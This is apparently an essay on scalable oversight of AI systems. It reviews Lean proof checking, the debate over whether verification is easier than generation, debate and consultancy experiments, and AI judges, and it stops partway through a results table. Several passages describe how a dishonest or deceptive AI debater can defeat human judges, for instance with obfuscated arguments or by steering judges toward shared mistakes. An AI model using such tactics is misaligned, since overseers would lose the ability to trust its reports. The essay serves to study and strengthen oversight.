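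The *Remarks*, written by nine mathematicians, gives a shorter version of the model's proof. They could shorten it because its ingredients were familiar, including a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich about infinite towers of number fields. After reading the model's argument, one of the nine, Will Sawin, saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many. The *Remarks* calls that part of the original "unnecessarily subtle". People who can simplify a proof have plainly understood it. Experts, most of whom probably believed the conjecture, had been unable to find this proof, but they could follow it. Expert reading is a useful check only while proofs like this remain easy enough for experts to follow.

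### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. In Lean, one of the best known, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof. A small core program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

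Such proofs can be far too long to read. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, producing about 100,000 lines for each page of the original. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has more than 175,000 modules that passed formal checks. But the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The human reader has to understand that line and the definitions behind it, but can leave Lean's kernel to check the 13 million lines of proof.

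People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. This was a real task for the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic settled on 2 December 2026 with a paper and a Lean proof by an internal Claude model. A Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles, and an operator moves the points of a space around in a linear way. The question was whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional, complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude built an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

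*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check in which the auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separately written kernels. They found only Lean's three standard axioms and none of the placeholders that Lean lets authors use for missing steps. To test one of the kernels, they also gave it a version with a necessary axiom removed, and the kernel rejected it.

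None of this would have helped if the theorem had been the wrong one. Per Enflo and Charles Read published counterexamples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, which have lengths but needn't have angles, so a formal statement about the wrong kind of space could have been true but already known. The statement also had to require closed subspaces, because without that requirement the answer to the question is yes. The auditors therefore expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it described closed subspaces of a Hilbert space. That takes expertise, but much less than finding the operator did.

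A formal proof can also rest on results that nobody has formalised. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that assumes two earlier theorems. Its developers compared the statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand. The kernel's guarantee then holds only if the assumed theorems are true as stated, so readers need to know which theorems those are.

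The Navier–Stokes problem shows how easily readers can mistake one theorem for another. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they can sometimes "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a Lean version. Live Science reported that month that the theorem covers a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The official prize problem allows such a force, but someone who saw only the headlines might imagine a fluid with no outside force. That is a separate theorem, which Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in November. Lean's kernel will accept a correct proof of either theorem, so the reader has to read the statement to find out which one was proved.

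### Is checking usually easier?

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. But Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, thinks, based on practical experience in research and development, that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he therefore rejects Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research.

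John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people get the impression that checking is easier than finding by looking at the wrong problems. Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so those problems can't show that checking is easier in general. Computer programs are a counterexample, because anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

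One reply to the post was that a customer doesn't have to accept every possible program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches, can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answered that this handles borderline cases but not an adversary, who will look for a case that seems obvious but isn't.

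The two sides also interpret everyday experience differently. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with much less effort than went into it. Wentworth explains this by saying that nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. If missing one error meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write one either. The two sides also disagree about software security. Showing that a program has no holes is very hard, like showing that a Sudoku has no solution, but once someone points out a hole, others can confirm it by attacking the program. Optimists conclude that AI systems can point out the holes. But fixing every hole an AI reports doesn't show that none are left.

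In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that people often don't know what to look for. For example, someone at a badly arranged desk adjusts their neck without noticing, and hours later doesn't know why it hurts. Someone buying a fridge can't write down a test for whether it is the best one by their own long-term values. Even a proof that it was the best would rest on assumptions about those values, and the buyer couldn't tell whether the assumptions were right.

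Critics objected that Wentworth had not addressed the comparison, because checking can be difficult and still be easier than making. A buyer who misses a fridge's faults would find it even harder to build a better fridge. That seems right, and it means Christiano's comparison still holds in most ordinary research and engineering. But the ministers need to be able to check the adviser's plan, and even if that takes only a hundredth of the ability needed to produce it, the general staff may not have that much. Wentworth similarly replied that if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they can't verify, being able to verify the others won't save them.

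Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it varies from question to question, even within one field. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. Checking is easy when people can state exactly what they want and a single example settles the matter, or when any error is likely to show up in whatever they test, soon enough to act on. It is hard when the claim is that something doesn't exist, when one hidden fault is enough to cause total failure, or when the people checking can't say what a good answer would look like. An adversary makes checking harder in all these cases, because it can choose which fault to introduce.

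"The rival will have two more brigades on the coast by the end of the month" is relatively easy to check. "No better option than withdrawal exists" is about as hard to check as a claim can be, and so is the claim that no policy gentler than a two-point rise would bring inflation down. The ministers could send back the forty pages and ask for a plan whose merits they can check. They might get one, but it would be the best plan that the adviser could make checkable. If the best plan overall is one that only the adviser can understand, the ministers will have turned it down.

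## Can a person check a long argument in small pieces?

The ministers can't follow all forty pages of the adviser's argument, but they may be able to check any one step of it. A person who checks enough steps might be able to evaluate a long argument without ever having the whole of it in mind. Whether this works depends on how often people make mistakes and whether anyone can tell them which steps to check.

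### Checkers who make mistakes

Interactive proofs assume that the checker carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, a person questions an LLM about a claim and checks each answer. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The model has separate targets for limiting the acceptance of false claims and the rejection of true ones.

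Suppose that a check passes a false claim half the time when the person does it correctly, as one round of Freivalds' test may, and that the person bungles one check in fifty. In the worst case, a bungled check always passes a false claim and always fails a true one. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then

1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51,

and the chance that it passes ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But a true claim gets through only if the person makes no mistake in any of the ten checks, and the chance of that is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

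| Number of checks | False claim accepted (at most) | True claim accepted (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 94% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 7 | 0.9% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

Someone who can tolerate 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection should make exactly five checks. No number of checks can guarantee false acceptance below 1% while keeping false rejection within 10%.

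More reliable checks would help more than additional ones. Suppose a second person repeats every failed check, and the two reject the claim only if both find a fault. If their mistakes are independent, a true claim survives ten checks 99.6% of the time, and false acceptance rises only to about 0.14%. These figures are much less reassuring against a deceptive system, because it can present accurate evidence in a way that misleads both people. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the limit on human error to hold after every possible exchange with the LLM, which a good average success rate doesn't establish.

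Splitting a check into pieces also leaves less effort for each piece. In one of their examples, a person could check a matrix product conclusively by redoing the whole multiplication correctly, but would manage that only 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. With five rounds of Freivalds' test and the same total effort, the person would accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on assumed difficulties that nobody has measured. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, one careful check would be good enough.

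Small checks don't work for the conference schedule. A perfect checker needed 299 random draws from a list of 100 requirements. A person who errs in one check in ten needs about 330, and will almost certainly make at least one mistake over that many checks, even if the schedule is correct.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a second LLM did the checking instead of a person. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of a stronger model's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same exam when checking GPT-5.5, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. It is still unknown how reliably people would carry out such checks.

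### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Most random checks land on steps that are fine. It would be more efficient if someone who understood the argument pointed to the worst step. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems, with each system rewarded for winning. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of objections without comparing everything about the two places.

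The method is most powerful when the systems can keep dividing the dispute in half. Suppose a system claims that there are 173 prime numbers from 1 to 1,024, when there are 172. Checking this directly would mean testing 1,024 numbers. Instead, the judge asks for a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 173, so the system might say 97 for the numbers up to 512 and 76 for the rest. A critic who knows that the second count should be 75 picks the upper half, and the system must then divide that half in two. After ten rounds, only one number is left. The judge tests it and finds that the system wrongly counted it as prime. If the original count had been right, a critic who disputed it would have ended up at a number the system had classified correctly, and would have lost.

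A calculation with 1,024 steps works the same way. The system states the result after step 512, and the critic says which half contains the error. Ten halvings narrow the search to a single step, and twenty would be enough for a calculation with a million steps.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by having two systems debate it, if both play optimally. Interactive proofs can do the same with only one system, but they need an exactly defined task. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem holds in general once the task includes questions that only a black box, such as a person's judgement, can answer. A judge can still check such tasks efficiently if two systems compete.

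In theory, debate takes very little of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (zeros and ones) a judge has to read. One system writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and the two values that went into it. For a question a million bits long, the judge reads only about twenty bits, most of which give the step's location. For any question that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the question's length. But the proof assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power, and whether real language models would come close is an open question.

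Optimal play is also a strong assumption. In the prime-counting example, the critic had to know the right count for every range. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they think experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any particular setting. The judge must also be able to settle the last step. As they point out, two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. A debate about the strait could easily end at a claim about what the rival's general intends, which no minister can check.

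### Obfuscated arguments

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors. The debater picks some number X and splits the claim in two: there is no factor below X, and there is none above it. The honest critic knows that at least one part is false but can't tell which. The critic has to guess again at each further split, so the step that finally reaches the judge is almost certain to be true, and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

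An obfuscated argument is a wrong argument whose flaw even an honest and capable critic cannot find with the effort available. If one of 1,024 steps is wrong and neither side knows which, each debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the wrong step. About 710 debates would give an even chance of finding the flaw, and more than 3,000 would give a 95% chance, so the judge would do better to read all 1,024 steps.

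Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, since the critic could explain to the judge why nobody should expect to find the factors. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater then supports that claim with another chosen in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

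The judge can't distrust an argument just for being long and complicated, because honest arguments can be too. In the physics debates, two honest arguments each contained about thirty claims when less than half of the argument had been unpacked. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, and that level of confidence is hard for a person to reach.

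They concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would probably find a flaw. It probably would if the argument is short, or if the conclusion is wrong only when many of the steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may be rightly 90% confident from long experience but unable to write down an argument a layperson could check. The adviser could be in the same position about the strait, and its forty pages might then be an honest attempt to justify something it knows in another way.

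### Ways round the problem

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, the system making the claim writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Any flaw must then be in one of those steps, and the critic can read them all. The honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed as the task grows, so a person might judge only a few sentences of an AI-drafted contract, whatever its length.

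Checking an argument in small pieces assumes that the system can write out the full argument, which may be unrealistic. A system may solve a problem in a few steps using concepts that people lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version with steps a person could judge may then be far too long to produce.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the argument doesn't have to be written out in full, and the critic states probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic gives each part a 75% chance of being true, while insisting that they aren't all true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether the critic's figure for it is too high or too low. If the prover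 splits every part into four again, for five rounds in total, there are 1,024 steps at the bottom, and the critic gives each about a 0.1% chance of being false. The prover gains only by spotting errors in these figures, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a critic can do this with about as much computation as the prover uses, as long as each split has only a few parts. But a critic can also defeat a true claim by giving slightly low probabilities to many parts. An honest prover is sure of winning only if it can answer every sub-question and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be flawed without overturning the majority. The procedure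 rejects correct arguments that are too fragile, and it protects against false claims only on average over many questions. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a simpler procedure with a stronger guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the critic can either dispute one part of the argument or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the adviser claims that most of 99 published studies support a policy, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. A critic who doesn't know which ones they are still has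 at least a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random. If the adviser lists only 50 studies, a single wrongly listed study could overturn the majority, and a random pick might find it only one time in fifty. In that case the critic can show that the argument is too sensitive, and the adviser loses.

Now suppose that each study's reliability depends in the same way on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. There are almost a million claims at the bottom, but a debate about a false conclusion has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim. About 190 debates, with one human judgement each, would therefore catch a false conclusion 95% of the time. This holds for every question, not just on average, and neither side can do better than to be honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure that treats human judgement as a black box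 can solve such problems with substantially fewer queries. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) goes back to a single prover and needs similar robustness. Li and colleagues say the method works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, or if those answers follow a special algebraic pattern.

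How easily the ministers can check the adviser's argument depends on its structure. If it cites thirty separate signs that the rival is preparing for war and needs only a majority of them to be right, a few random checks could reveal a false claim. Random checks are less useful if the argument is a series of thirty inferences that must all hold, because one wrong inference is enough to ruin the argument and most checks will miss the error.

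These results also treat the human judge's answers as correct by definition. If the judge errs 2% of the time and one lost debate is enough to reject a claim, a true claim would survive 190 debates only about 2% of the time. Having a second person review every failed step would raise that to 93%, but only if the two people's mistakes were independent. A dishonest debater could make their mistakes coincide by steering the debate towards steps that nearly everyone misjudges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

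### When each judge sees only one step

William Saunders and colleagues (2020) at the research organisation Ought tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one step. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported it with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. The judges, who hadn't read the review, each estimated how likely one claim was to be true given the evidence for it. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers accepted an argument only if every step passed.

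People made 2,722 judgements about the 49 arguments, and they often disagreed widely about the same step. With the most favourable rule for combining their answers, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and other reasonable rules gave 55% to 67%. The method could identify some bad arguments, but the verdict depended heavily on how the researchers combined the answers.

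Under one of the rules, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could show it.

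Another claim, that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world, was false. The reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The supporting claims, about the film's politics and the reviewer's pleasure that it was spreading, seemed convincing together. The second expert couldn't point out the mistake in how they were combined because the rules allowed only quotations.

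Some of these problems came from the experiment's design. The researchers thought that written rebuttals, better training for judges and larger arguments would help. But the theoretical work on debate relies on people to tell whether the parts of an argument, if true, would establish its conclusion, and these judges often couldn't do that with one-page film reviews.

### Specialists who rule answers out

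Another approach divides the question by field instead of the argument into steps. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses judgements like this to estimate how often an AI system is right, even when no single person can answer the questions.

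Suppose each question has four possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer from that field is correct. If the specialist says no, this rules out one of the three wrong answers, and each was equally likely to be the one ruled out. When the AI is wrong, it should therefore have chosen the ruled-out answer a third of the time. So if the AI chooses a ruled-out answer on 5% of the questions, it is probably wrong on about 15% and right on 85%. For *K* possible answers, where *q* is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out answer, the formula is

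accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

A "no" from a specialist gives less information than the correct answer would. If the AI is right 85% of the time, an equally precise estimate requires about 3.4 times as many questions when each has four options, and about 10.4 times as many when each has ten. The formula also assumes that the specialists are right. If they wrongly ruled out the correct answer one time in fifty, an AI that was right 85% of the time would appear to be right about 83% of the time. Yin and colleagues tried the method on standard tests for language models, including questions from medicine and finance, and found that it could estimate a model's accuracy without an answer key.

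The method could help a government build a track record for its adviser on questions that cross several fields. It can't show whether a particular answer is right, unless a specialist can rule that answer out. It also needs a list of possible answers that each belong to one field. A naval officer might be able to rule out a blockade as the rival's aim, and an economist might rule out a seizure of the port's oil terminals. But "withdraw the ships" doesn't belong to any one field. It could be the wrong decision even if naval, economic and diplomatic specialists each accepted their part of the argument, because the adviser might have combined the parts incorrectly.

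## Does hearing two AI systems argue help people judge?

The theory of debate treats the judge's answers as correct by definition, so only experiments can show whether real judges decide better after hearing two systems argue. The ministers could ask a second AI system, as capable as the adviser, to argue for keeping the warships in the strait, let each system answer the other, and then decide.

In a consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. Zhang and colleagues point out that people are often in this position now, when they decide whether to accept a single model's answer. Researchers use consultancy as the main comparison for debate, and they usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. An adviser with a good record is right much more than half the time, so this version of consultancy is easy to beat.

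### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges hadn't read. In each debate, two people who could read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them. The quotations revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, yet judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for one answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

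When GPT-4 argued, debate made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used, and it was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it was a consultant for the wrong answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, using the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument. This time debate helped both human and AI judges.

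| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This was encouraging because it suggested that debate might work better as AI systems improve.

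### Why hidden evidence is a special case

The judges and debaters in these experiments differed in what they had read, but not necessarily in how well they could reason. A judge who sees the decisive sentence of a story can understand it as well as the debater who quotes it. Debate helps because one debater always has a reason to quote that sentence.

The ministers' problem is partly like this, because a second system can produce an intercepted message that the adviser left out. But the ministers already have the forty pages, and their main difficulty is telling whether the conclusion follows from them. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but it can't confirm that a rival general will see withdrawal as weakness.

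Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with and without hidden information, using AI models as judges. In three of their nine sets of questions, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate generally beat consultancy in both cases. Letting the judge answer alone was a harder baseline to beat. Debate beat it when the article was hidden, except with the weakest judge, although giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, judges moderately weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone.

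The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this information.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, as a real adviser normally does. Judges mostly accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the consultant, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

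Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose a debate raises the share of bad advice the ministers reject from 20% to 50%, but lowers the share of good advice they accept from 95% to 85%. They will then make fewer mistakes only if the adviser is wrong more than 25% of the time. If accepting bad advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the debate is worth having if the adviser is wrong more than about 3% of the time.

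### People judging claims outside their field

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test with human judges and no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 specialist subtopics in ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computing. People who weren't experts in these areas made 507 judgements across five experiments.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for research into them and concluded they weren't viable. After reading a three-round debate, they answered the specific question again. The truthful side cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered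 service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide which side to believe.

In the main debate experiment, 38 of the 92 participants (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, while 35 were wrong both times. A difference of nineteen to four is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

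Hearing from only one AI system (consultancy) did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 participants. Sixteen people switched to the right answer and eighteen to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. The ministers have heard only from the adviser, so they too could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

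The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below 50%, largely by design. The researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief, and wrote false specific statements that fitted it. Debate raised the accuracy of people with the false belief from 20% to 44%, still below chance. Even the overall accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, since tossing a coin for 92 questions would give at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrected more people than it misled, but only weak evidence that the judges did better than chance after it.

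Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their result was not statistically significant. They asked another 89 people about a different subtopic from the one in the debate, and 58.4% answered correctly. The plausible range for the true figure was 49% to 67%, so these people may have done no better than guessing. The ministers shouldn't assume that a good debate about the rival's supply ships will help them judge its intentions.

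Someone who is right 57.6% of the time is wrong more than two times in five, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to risk a war. If the ministers did no better, and the adviser was right 95% of the time when honest, the adviser would still be more likely to be right than they would, unless the chance that it was deliberately deceiving them was above 39%.

### Several judges

To see whether it helps to have several judges, as a cabinet does, Carro and colleagues sorted answers they had already collected into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's stated confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, weighting by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups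 than a simple majority did (47 versus 45).

This gain is about what we would expect from majority voting. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 65 people. But ministers who hear the same debate are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If an argument misleads most of those who hear it, adding more judges makes the wrong verdict more likely.

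After reading a debate, some participants discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. This didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Confidence after a debate had been a useful signal of accuracy. Among participants who had read a debate on the subtopic, 61% answered correctly, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. The ministers should therefore write down their votes and their confidence before they start talking, because the discussion may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

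### AI judges

A government could have a weaker AI system that it trusts do the judging. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges and found mixed results. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Newer models have since surpassed all three. Many of the models tested also knew most of the answers beforehand, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

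Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies also tended to give in to the majority, even when it was wrong. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, minority judges given a true general belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while those given a false belief abandoned the wrong answer only 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models did better, and with seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

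Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation of why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, and neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. They compared this debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

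Debate helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The researchers used a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in the three successful pairings, although simpler instructions to the judge cut one of those gains to about 7 points. Debate had no detectable benefit in the other two.

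The successful pairings differed from the others in two ways: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism for itself. These judges did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy but in only 31% after a debate. With a critic present, it tended to summarise what each side had said instead of working through the problem.

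This explanation is plausible but not established, since the experiment had only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge checks carefully but the critic has nothing to add, or when a good critic is paired with a judge that doesn't check.

In the programming tests, adding a second consultant with its own solution didn't close the gap with debate, so the extra benefit didn't come from more advocacy. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and in the successful pairings the judge reached the same verdict with or without the later rounds at least 94% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three, and in Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions.

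### What the judge must still do alone

A judge doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. In one of the successful pairings, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. But each puzzle comes with worked examples, and a critic could point to one that the proposed rule got wrong. The judge then had to apply the rule to that example and compare its result with the one given. In the programming problems, a critic could give an input for which the program would produce the wrong output, and the judge could trace the program on that input.

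Debate can help when a judge is too weak to find an error but strong enough to confirm it once someone points it out. A judge that can find the error alone needs a critic less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in one programming test with a model as strong as the debaters, the benefit of debate over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic while scores with debate hardly changed. A judge that can't follow the objection gains nothing from hearing it, as happened with the logic puzzles in Kenton and colleagues' study.

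A single critique of the forty pages could therefore help the ministers as much as a long debate, as long as they can check its objections. Suppose the second system says that the adviser assumed the rival's tankers can't reach the strait before winter, and that two of them are already in port. The ministers can look for that assumption in the forty pages and photograph the port. They also need to judge whether the conclusion depends on it, because the adviser could be wrong about the tankers and still be right about the war. They could ask the adviser to redo its analysis with the tankers in port, but then they would be relying on the adviser again.

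Now suppose the second system objects that the adviser has misjudged how the rival's leaders would react to a withdrawal. Even if the second system is right and explains its reasons clearly, ministers who cannot check those reasons learn only that two capable systems disagree, and they are again novices choosing between two experts.

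## Do people notice when a usually better system is wrong?

If an adviser is right 95% of the time, a person who checks its answers can improve on it only in the other 5% of cases. To do so, the person has to notice enough of the errors without rejecting too many right answers. In a debate, a second system can point out the errors, but most people who use AI have only one system and their own judgement.

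### Answering what you know

An early experiment suggested that people could do this well. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people question a chatbot as much as they liked before answering multiple-choice questions. Some were exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. Others were about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and people had five minutes for each. People with the model did better than either did alone:

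| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
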